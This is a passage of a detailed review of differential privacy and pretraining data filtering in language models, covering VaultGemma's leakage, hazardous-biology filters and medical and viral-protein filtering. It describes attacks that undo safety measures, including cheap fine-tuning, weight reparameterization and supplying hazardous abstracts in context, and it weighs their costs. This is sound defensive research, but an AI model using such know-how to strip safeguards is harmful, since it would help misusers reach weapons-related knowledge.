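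| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and McKenna (2025), announcing VaultGemma for Google, say its quality is comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 3 probably overstates slightly how much private training lowers quality, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 design and data. But the loss is large, and VaultGemma scores below GPT-2 on HellaSwag.

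### Why private models stay small

More computing power does not easily close this gap. McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise and used the results to predict how best to use a given amount of compute. The best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one, and much of the compute went into larger batches instead. Beyond a certain point, extra compute sometimes barely helped unless the developer also had more data or accepted a larger epsilon.

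Computing a gradient for every record is also awkward on current hardware. Software for training large models usually splits the weights and gradients across many chips, which conflicts with clipping each record's gradient separately. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes privately training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of answers to favor the one people had preferred. Training took six times as long as usual and needed more than 80 gigabytes of memory per GPU, and larger models ran out of memory. Even at an epsilon of 16, a weak guarantee, the model ranked the preferred answer higher only 55% of the time, compared with 64% after ordinary training.

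No larger privately pretrained model seems to have followed VaultGemma. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page describes only the 1-billion-parameter version, and researchers studying private pretraining in September and November 2026 still used that model.

### Ten copies of a phone number

The guarantee covers one sequence at a time. If a phone number appears in two sequences, removing both can change a probability by the factor for the first multiplied by the factor for the second. For k sequences the limit is therefore

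(e^ε)ᵏ = e^(kε)

At an epsilon of 2, this grows very quickly. The table applies it to the attacker who must guess seven digits, again ignoring delta.

| Sequences containing the number | Maximum factor | Attacker's maximum chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 2 | 55 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 0.2% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 12% |
| 10 | 485 million | No limit |

With ten copies, e²⁰ times one in 10 million is about 48. No probability can exceed 1, so the formula rules out nothing.

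This simple calculation is slightly too pessimistic. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove that when a record has two or more copies, no training procedure can produce as large an effect as the simple formula allows. They measure the effect as the largest possible gap in any score from 0 to 1 between models trained with and without the record. At an epsilon of 2, their exact formula allows a gap of 0.86 for two copies, compared with 0.96 under the simple formula. For ten copies, the exact formula allows 0.99995, so the correction makes no practical difference. For the phone number, the exact method puts the attacker's maximum chance at 99.8%.

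Private training therefore still depends on deduplication. The two methods complement each other because deduplication does nothing for a secret that appears only once, while the privacy guarantee is strongest for such secrets. Near-duplicates count as copies here too, so if a developer misses nine lightly edited versions of a page, the guarantee no longer covers the phone number on it.

Developers also repeat text on purpose. Sinha and colleagues drew more heavily on better sources, so a document could appear in the training mix up to seven times, though documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. Each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee, so the limit for a document with seven copies rises from 7.4 to 1.2 million, even if the document exists only once on the web.

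### Repeated passages from the Pile

The million samples in Google's memorization test came from across the training data, so most were unlikely to leak from any model. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran the same 50-token test on text that is much more likely to leak, using 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile.

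VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of the endings exactly. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained similarly but without a privacy guarantee, reproduced 10.9%, and Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 10.7%. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2 2B. On this kind of text, private training seems to have cut copying by less than a third.

Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm whether or how often it contained these passages. Some endings may also have been predictable, and the team did not test comparable unseen text to find out how many. But at least one was the second half of a hash, an effectively random string that a model would be very unlikely to guess. These results don't contradict Google's guarantee, because five copies of a passage in the training data are enough to raise the limit on any change in probability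 to a factor of 22,000.

### One sequence or one person

VaultGemma protects individual sequences, and critics can fairly object that people care about their own privacy, since one person's information can appear in many sequences. Someone's address may be on a club website, in a court record and in several old forum posts. Even a single document can repeat a detail across sequences. A 10,000-token court judgment fills about ten, so if it names the defendant throughout, the name has the same protection as the phone number with ten copies.

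Sinha and McKenna reply that a sequence was the natural unit for a mixture of web pages, code and articles, and that protecting whole users would be better where it is clear which text belongs to which user. A company that trains on its customers' emails could do this by treating everything one customer wrote as a single record. McKenna and colleagues note that their predictions still apply then, if the developer counts people instead of examples. A million customers with 100 emails each would count as a million records rather than 100 million, and private training works less well with fewer records.

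That is a good answer to the objection for customer data, but not for pretraining on web text, where nobody can reliably link every page to the people it mentions. A guarantee for each author would not be enough either, because much of what the web reveals about a person comes from pages other people wrote.

### New secrets in fine-tuning

VaultGemma's guarantee covers only its pretraining data. In the November 2026 audit by Noor and colleagues, VaultGemma was the only model that always leaked less than half of the planted email addresses and phone numbers. After ordinary fine-tuning, it still leaked 6.3% of those that appeared 20 times and 45.8% of those that appeared 50 times.

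VaultGemma may have leaked less just because it learned less from the new data. On one task in the same fine-tuning data, judging how two sentences relate, it reached 54% accuracy, while the other three models reached 75% to 87%.

The team also fine-tuned each model with clipping but no noise, and again with both, for full private training at an epsilon of 5. With clipping alone, Llama 3.2 1B leaked almost none of the secrets that had ten copies, down from 64%, but it still leaked every secret that had 50. Gemma 3 1B leaked 83% of the secrets that had 50 copies, up from 62% without clipping. With both clipping and noise, the team recovered no secrets in 9,600 tests across the four models, and ten random attempts per secret also failed.

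This is far better protection than the mathematics guarantees. At an epsilon of 5, the limit for 50 copies is a factor of e²⁵⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit. The formula covers the worst case over all possible datasets and attacks, whereas Noor and colleagues tested only two simple ways of prompting. A more determined attacker might recover something, but the experiment suggests that the noise can hide even heavily repeated secrets in practice.

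Accuracy on the sentence task fell sharply for some models, from 79% to 47% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 54% to 32% for VaultGemma. VaultGemma's score is about what guessing among three answers would achieve. Its perfect result on leakage is therefore weak evidence, because it had learned almost nothing that it could leak. Gemma 2 2B provides stronger evidence, because it leaked none of the secrets and still reached 74% accuracy, down from 87%.

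### More false statements

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that privately trained models, which can't learn rare facts, tend to state wrong facts rather than say less. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles, split the articles into separate claims, and had another language model check each claim against the real article. The table shows the average share of claims that were correct.

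| Articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 43.2% | 49.4% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Science topics | 39.5% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Random topics | 22.0% | 28.7% | 26.6% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL even on the science articles. These all date from after 2020, so GPT-2 XL cannot have trained on them, while VaultGemma probably did.

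Private fine-tuning had a smaller effect. The team fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles it had not seen. On AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private training at an epsilon of 16, and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8. Without fine-tuning, 32.9% were correct, so the stricter setting brought no measurable gain in knowledge. Five graduate students who checked a sample by hand also found more unsupported claims from the private model.

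On many science topics, the privately fine-tuned model made more false claims than the ordinary one, even though its perplexity was lower. Most of the earlier comparisons between private training and scrubbing used perplexity to measure quality, so they may have underestimated how much private training harms a model that has to answer factual questions.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise flattens the models' predictions. After private fine-tuning, the models spread their probability over more possible next tokens, which makes wrong names and dates more likely to appear.

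The team trained the small GPT-2 model for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, to find out how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. These thresholds would not apply to VaultGemma, which learned some facts at an epsilon of 2 because its noise was spread over batches of half a million sequences. But they show that private training can keep a model from learning harmless rare facts along with private ones.

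### Knowledge in thousands of documents

Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide information that appears in many. This is sensible for privacy, since a fact that appears on thousands of pages is rarely secret.

The guarantee weakens as more sequences contain the same information, so private training is the wrong tool for keeping a dangerous subject out of a model. The methods of virology appear in thousands of papers and textbooks, and no useful limit remains after ten sequences. A developer could try a much smaller epsilon, but it would have to be 0.0002 to hold the effect of 10,000 sequences to a factor of 7.4. The same limit would apply to any other 10,000 sequences, including those that teach ordinary biology, because private training does not distinguish sequences by subject.

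## Leaving weapons-related knowledge out of pretraining

To keep a whole subject out of a model, a developer has to find the documents that teach it and train without them. Two teams published tests of this approach in August 2025, one from Anthropic and the other from the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. Each team trained matching models from scratch, with and without documents on weapons-related science, and compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

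Both used questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Experts wrote its biology questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what someone would need to misuse a pathogen. Researchers can therefore publish their results in detail, but a low score is only indirect evidence that a model could not help anyone build a weapon.

### Six ways to find a hazardous document

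In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) set out to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic's models. They needed a classifier to give each document a hazard score, so that they could delete every document scoring above a chosen cutoff.

The team tried six ways to identify hazardous documents. The one that took the least compute measured how densely names from a list of hazardous items appeared in a document. Another learned from labeled examples which words and word pairs signal hazardous text. A third compared the predictions of two language models, one of them specialized in hazardous documents, and flagged text that the specialized model predicted much better. Two more used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document by written rules about what counts as hazardous.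 The last used a much smaller model fine-tuned on labeled examples.

The team had no labeled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions, and a version of it without refusals wrote the hazardous ones by answering WMDP questions. The team scored most of the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall:

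F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter with 60% precision and 90% recall has an F1 of 0.72, and a perfect filter has an F1 of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues scanned the corpus with the small model and tested whether adding either the list of names or Claude 3.5 Sonnet would improve the result. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool to keep the two datasets the same size.

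Adding the list of names made no consistent difference. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step made the filter ineffective, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier with the best test score did so badly because real web documents differ from the synthetic ones, and because hazard may be too subtle to define in written rules, while a fine-tuned classifier can learn to recognize it from examples.

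The first reason seems especially plausible because every synthetic document answered an exam question and came from the same model, whereas a web page may mention a hazardous detail in the middle of a long article about something else. The team also read samples of the flagged documents and found them correctly classified, but that checks precision and not recall.

### Why 2.9 points count as a third

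With the small model alone as the filter, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because each question has four choices, so a model that knows nothing would still score about 25%. They compare only the points above chance:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost 2.9 of the original 8.7 points, or a third. Without the correction for guessing, the reduction would be 9%. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could plausibly be between about a quarter and two-fifths.

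The correction is fair, but it can hide how little the unfiltered model knew. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. By this estimate, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%.

The filter caused no significant loss on general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Results for mathematics were too noisy to show a clear effect. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and do not report how much text they removed. They also did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

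### A list of 6,178 terms

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did test that in *Deep Ignorance* (2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), which also describes the filter in much more detail. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens that included more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions. The filtered models saw a little of their data twice so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

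The filter can work in two steps, starting with a keyword list. To build the list, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the 24,453 papers on hazard-related biology that WMDP's makers had collected. They kept 6,178 terms that were much more typical of these papers than of general biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the web text, stay in the corpus without further checks.

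In the second step, a small classifier estimates the probability that each remaining document is hazardous. Nearly all the labeled examples were scientific papers, so the team had a model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles, and added web pages that another model had labeled. This reduced the mismatch between test documents and real ones, a problem that may have misled the Anthropic team.

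O'Brien and colleagues compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter deletes every document with at least two of the terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of the final-stage documents. The weak filter treats the pretraining documents the same way but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

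Most of the deleted documents were probably harmless. On a labeled test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the harmful documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were harmful. For another model, the team filtered the pretraining corpus using both steps and a cutoff of 50% probability. This removed only 0.94% of the documents, about a ninth of what the keyword list alone removed. A developer could avoid some of this waste by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing tokens suppresses a subject equally well with less harm to other abilities.

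Building and running both steps on the whole corpus took 0.83% as many calculations as training a model. The share of machine time was larger, since filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,900 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 GPU-hours to train one model. The GPUs may have been idle for part of the filtering, because the keyword search runs on ordinary processors. A developer can also filter a corpus once and train many models on it.

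### Repairing the exam

O'Brien and colleagues had to fix the test before they could measure the filter's effect. Anyone who always chose the longest answer would score 46% on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. Three language models given the answer choices without the questions scored between 50% and 55%, about twice the rate of random guessing.

The researchers made two new versions of the test. For the first, they deleted the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the choices alone, leaving 868. For the second, they showed the model only the question and computed the probability it assigned to each possible answer, adjusting for length, so the model couldn't compare the choices with one another. Questions with answers such as "all of the above" don't work in this format, so the second version has 1,076 questions.

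Repairing the test made a large difference. The model with the strong filter scored 49% on the flawed questions and 35% on the rest. On its own, its 40% score on the original test would suggest that it still knew a good deal.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, flawed questions removed | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard-related biology, choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
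| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when the choices were hidden, but kept some ability when the choices were visible. On Anthropic's measure, which counts only points above chance, the strong filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's score on the multiple-choice version, and the weak filter 50%. Some of the remaining points may come from clues the repair missed, or from using general biology to rule out wrong answers.

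Filtering had little effect on the general tests, although the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The weak filter's apparent gain on LAMBADA is probably mostly noise, because O'Brien and colleagues report 51.9% for the unfiltered model in another table.

The gap in hazard scores between the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one did not come from unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format, although filtering might have removed questions that teach it. The team fine-tuned both models on almost 100,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that matched the keyword list. Both improved by about two points on the hazard-related questions, which left the gap about the same.

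### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, and with a version of circuit breaking strengthened by adversarial training. Before tampering, the methods were about equally effective. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more when the model could see the answer choices, and filtering lowered them slightly more when it could not.

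They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning each model on the WMDP papers. They made two passes over the papers, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps, and repeated the attack four times. The longest attack in the ten earlier studies they list had 3,000 steps. This was also a hard test of the filter because WMDP's makers had drawn the exam questions from the same collection of papers.

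EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the experiment, reports that every model improved under this attack. The models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little fine-tuning. The filtered models learned more slowly and were still noticeably worse at the end.

The difference between the methods was even clearer when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazard-related questions did not change. A user could therefore disable circuit breaking by accident while adapting a model to an ordinary task, and an attacker could disable it without hazardous data.

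Both results make sense if circuit breaking leaves most of the knowledge in the weights, where almost any further training may uncover it. A filtered model has to learn the missing facts, which Wikipedia articles about other subjects don't contain.

Circuit breaking held up better than filtering when the prompt included 16 example questions with answers. Directly altering the filtered models' internal calculations raised their scores on the multiple-choice version of the test, but not on the version with hidden choices. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this attack brought out general test-taking tricks. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to both attacks.

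The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by training the model on false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers with errors and added these versions to the final training stage. This gave no clear benefit and often raised scores on the hazard-related questions. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the test.

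### When the answer is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each, meant to be hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the abstract at hand. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it.

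This happens because the filter is designed to preserve general reading ability. A model that can answer questions about a passage on cooking can do the same with a passage on viruses, unless something prevents it. Circuit breaking interferes with reading hazardous text, and models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted this test. But fine-tuning removes that protection, and no model resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied abstracts.

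The weakness matters more as models gain access to search engines. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for a document can also read it without a model, so the model adds little. That argument is fair for a single clear abstract but less convincing when the material is scattered or highly technical, since explaining and combining sources is much of what people use language models for.

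The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without hazardous biology and then give approved researchers a version connected to a specialist database.

### Undoing the filter for fifty dollars

The filtered model resisted 10,000 steps, but the computing time for that many steps is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. They base this on the time O'Brien and colleagues report for their attacks, about 17 hours on two GPUs for four runs. One full run would take about 10 GPU-hours, less than a thousandth of the GPU time needed to train the model. At $5 per GPU-hour, that run would cost about $50.

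The estimate assumes that one such run is enough to undo the filter, but EleutherAI reports that the filtered models were still behind when the runs ended. A complete recovery might therefore cost more, but a run ten times as long would still cost only about $500, so this hardly weakens the objection. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

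They reply that the data would be the expensive part. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they think assembling good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands. Maiwald and colleagues also note that their figure assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset, and that some attackers may lack the skill to fine-tune a model.

The $200,000 figure overstates the obstacle because it includes the cost of writing an exam, which an attacker would not need. The documents a filter removes also come largely from the public web, so someone else can find them. It is still hard to recognize which documents matter and whether they are accurate. Filtering therefore protects most against people without expertise in the subject and much less against a trained biologist with a modest budget. O'Brien and colleagues add that dangerous information may be harder to assemble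 than the harmless stand-in they used, but nobody has measured how much of it an attack would need.

### The same model in different numbers

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a second objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the number of steps a model needs to relearn a subject depends partly on how its weights are written down, which has nothing to do with what it knows.

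Imagine a tiny model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. Only their product affects the answer, so a = 1 and b = 1 give the same model as a = 4 and b = 0.25. But the two versions learn at different speeds. If the product should be t, one small training step of size η changes it by about

η × (t − ab) × (a² + b²)

The last factor is 2 for the first version and about 16 for the second, so the second learns about eight times as fast. Language models also contain weights that matter only in combination. Someone who has the weights can therefore rewrite them so that the model gives the same answers but learns faster or slower, without new data or training.

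Rosati and colleagues did this with the unfiltered model and the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned each model on 1,172 WMDP biology questions, in 293 steps of four questions, and tested it on 100 others. They ran each attack three times, with the questions in a different order each time. The table shows the average results and, in the last column, the typical number of steps before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

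| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Steps to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rewriting the filtered model's weights let it match the unfiltered model on the training questions. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made that model look more resistant than the filtered one, even though its training data included all the hazardous documents. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the earlier results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model".

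That conclusion goes too far. Accuracy on new questions is the better measure of recovered knowledge, because a model can memorize the training questions. On new questions, the filtered model trailed the unfiltered one by 14.7 points before rewriting and 6 points after, so rewriting seems to have closed more than half of the gap.

Even these figures are uncertain, because with only 100 test questions, chance alone can easily move a score by 5 points. Repeating the attack three times on the same questions doesn't remove that error. The 6-point gap could therefore be chance, or the true gap could be considerably larger. The attack was also short, with 293 steps compared with about 10,000 in the original study.

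Another problem is that Rosati and colleagues used the original WMDP exam, including questions that a model can answer from the choices alone. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and two of their four models did no better than that on new questions. Training on exam questions instead of scientific papers may also have taught the models how the exam's writers think. O'Brien and colleagues had measured 52.8% for the unfiltered model on the full exam before any attack. The slowed version scored 42.7%, so the fine-tuning may have damaged it rather than merely made it slow to learn.

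The mathematical part of the argument is stronger. Rosati and colleagues describe a model that predicts a × x, where x is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is always x. When a = 0, the model always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. But one training step of size 1 changes a to 1, which makes every prediction correct. The model learns this quickly because its input is already the answer and it has only one number to adjust.

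A filtered language model could be in a similar position for some questions, if it learned most of the relevant biology from permitted documents. But it would still have to learn an arbitrary fact, such as the result of a particular experiment, from some source. No method of setting the weights can supply such a fact by itself, which may be why harmless fine-tuning did not help the filtered models.

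A developer can't treat resistance to a given number of training steps as a guarantee. An attacker can choose the version of the weights that learns fastest, so a fair test of tamper resistance has to include that version. Rosati and colleagues make this narrower claim and say filtering can still be useful. Nobody has yet repeated the full 10,000-step attack with rewritten weights and the repaired exam.

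### What developers say they filter

Published experiments are a poor guide to what companies do with their own models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it had filtered the pretraining data of that year's open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies have the resources for such filtering but reveal almost nothing about it. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned harmful-content filters explained what they removed, how much they removed, or how they measured the effect.

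The 2026 documents are no more specific. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. The training-data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a data processing pipeline and the reduction of personal information, but not weapons. The training-data summary that OpenAI wrote for European regulators doesn't list the subjects its safety filtering covers either. In that summary, OpenAI says it may use keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files to exclude illegal content. Illegal content is a different category from weapons-related knowledge, since most hazardous biology is legal to publish.

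Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 system card for the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists "deduplication and classification" among the methods Anthropic used to filter training data. The training-data section does not specify what the classifiers detect, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic used anything like the filter from its own experiment. The two models have the same weights, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Any hazardous biology that Mythos 5 learned in training is therefore also in Fable 5, which depends on those safeguards to keep users from reaching it.

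## How the effect changes with model size: medical text and viral proteins

The experiments on weapons-related knowledge each tested a single model size, so they can't show how the effect of filtering changes with size. Two teams have since trained filtered models in a range of sizes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed medical text from the training data of language models. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues reported removing viral proteins from the training data of models that read protein sequences. Both teams found that filtering set larger models back further on the removed subject, but they disagree about how the effort needed to restore the lost ability changes with model size.

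### Finding the medical words on a page

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Models this small are too weak to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. The forget domain included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology. The retain domain included the rest of biology, which is close enough to medicine that a careless filter would hurt the models' performance on it.

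Filtering whole documents works poorly for this kind of text. The team's document classifier flagged 18% of pages as medical, but only about half the tokens on those pages were medical, so deleting them would remove about as much harmless text as medical text. Yet 77% of all pages contained at least one medical token. For example, an article about growing vegetables without soil may mention food poisoning in one sentence, and a document filter has to either delete the whole article or keep that sentence.

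To filter single tokens, the team first needed examples of medical tokens. They found these with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. They used an existing one built for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had Claude models describe the features and pick out the medical ones, and kept 600. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features responded far more strongly than usual (four standard deviations above their average). They then extended the label to neighboring tokens with a weaker response, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

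Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team used these labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier reads text in both directions, because only the surrounding words show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. It reached an F1 of 0.89 on web pages.

Rathi and Radford then compared two ways of filtering a token. Loss masking leaves the token in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder. Suppose the filtered token is "ibuprofen" in the sentence "She took ibuprofen and went back to work". With masking, the word is still part of the input when the model learns to predict the rest of the sentence, so the model may pick up something about how people use it. Removal leaves the model less to learn from, but it also makes the text less coherent.

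To compare token and document filtering, the team trained 521-million-parameter models with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered out. When the two methods harmed medical prediction equally, token filtering consistently harmed biology prediction less.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The team measured ability mainly by loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity and is lower when a model predicts text better. They expressed the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. If C is the compute used to train a filtered model, and C₀ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text, then

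slowdown = C / C₀

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. This means an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered one on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the training compute.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes. The team trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. The square root of 30 is about 5.5, so the document-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one with about 330 million.

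The larger figure is less certain because it seems to depend on extending a trend line to an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, which would be smaller than any in the range the team describes. Compute ratios also make differences in loss look large, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 10%, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean that the unfiltered model's loss was about a third lower than the filtered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean that it was about 14% lower.

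The slowdown grew with model size for every kind of filtering. As models grow, filtered ones improve at medicine more slowly than unfiltered ones because they have so little medical text to learn from.

### Medical questions, answered and refused

Loss on medical text could overstate how well token filtering works, because masking keeps the model from being trained to predict medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore also fine-tuned their largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

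They then asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering cut the rate of correct answers by a factor of at least ten (the paper gives both 10 and 20), while document filtering reduced it less. One token-filtered model gave bullying and social media as causes of botulism. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, several filtered models interpreted "cold" as low temperature.

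The team tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its training data. They trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tried new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering did poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

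Rathi and Radford think the models learn to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than recognizing medicine. In a test of this idea on small models, token filtering made it harder to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, both of which were missing from the training data. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a whole removed subject, but would struggle to teach it different rules for different parts of that subject.

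### Mislabeled tokens

The classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. To find out how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of its labels. If the classifier is right with probability a and each label flips with probability r, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The second term covers correct labels that stay correct, and the third covers wrong labels that a flip corrects. When a is 0.89, flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even small increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective, but further increases mattered less once the rate was already high.

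A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its cutoff, but this also removes more harmless text. Losing that text affected larger models less because they could learn the permitted subjects from less text. But the more aggressive filters still made the models worse at everything.

The labels can be fairly crude. Token classifiers were only slightly worse when they were trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, with every token in them given the same label. Starting to filter early matters more than labeling precisely. Models that trained on unfiltered text for the first 40% of pretraining lost about nine-tenths of the filter's effect.

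### Viral proteins at five sizes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in millions of these strings. Biologists use such models for tasks such as estimating how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, all with the architecture of the widely used ESM-2 family.

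The viral protein experiment tested four filters, each broader than the last. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the training sequences. The second removed proteins from all viruses that infect animals, plants or other organisms with complex cells (0.26%), and the third removed proteins from every virus (0.88%). The broadest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones (4.8%). Sorting proteins by species of origin is far more reliable than judging whether a web page is hazardous, so this experiment shows how well filtering can work when the labels are accurate.

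The table shows the effect of removing every virus from the training data. The middle column gives the increase in loss on viral proteins. The last column gives the change in agreement between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Parameters | Added loss on viral proteins | Change in agreement on viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
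| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
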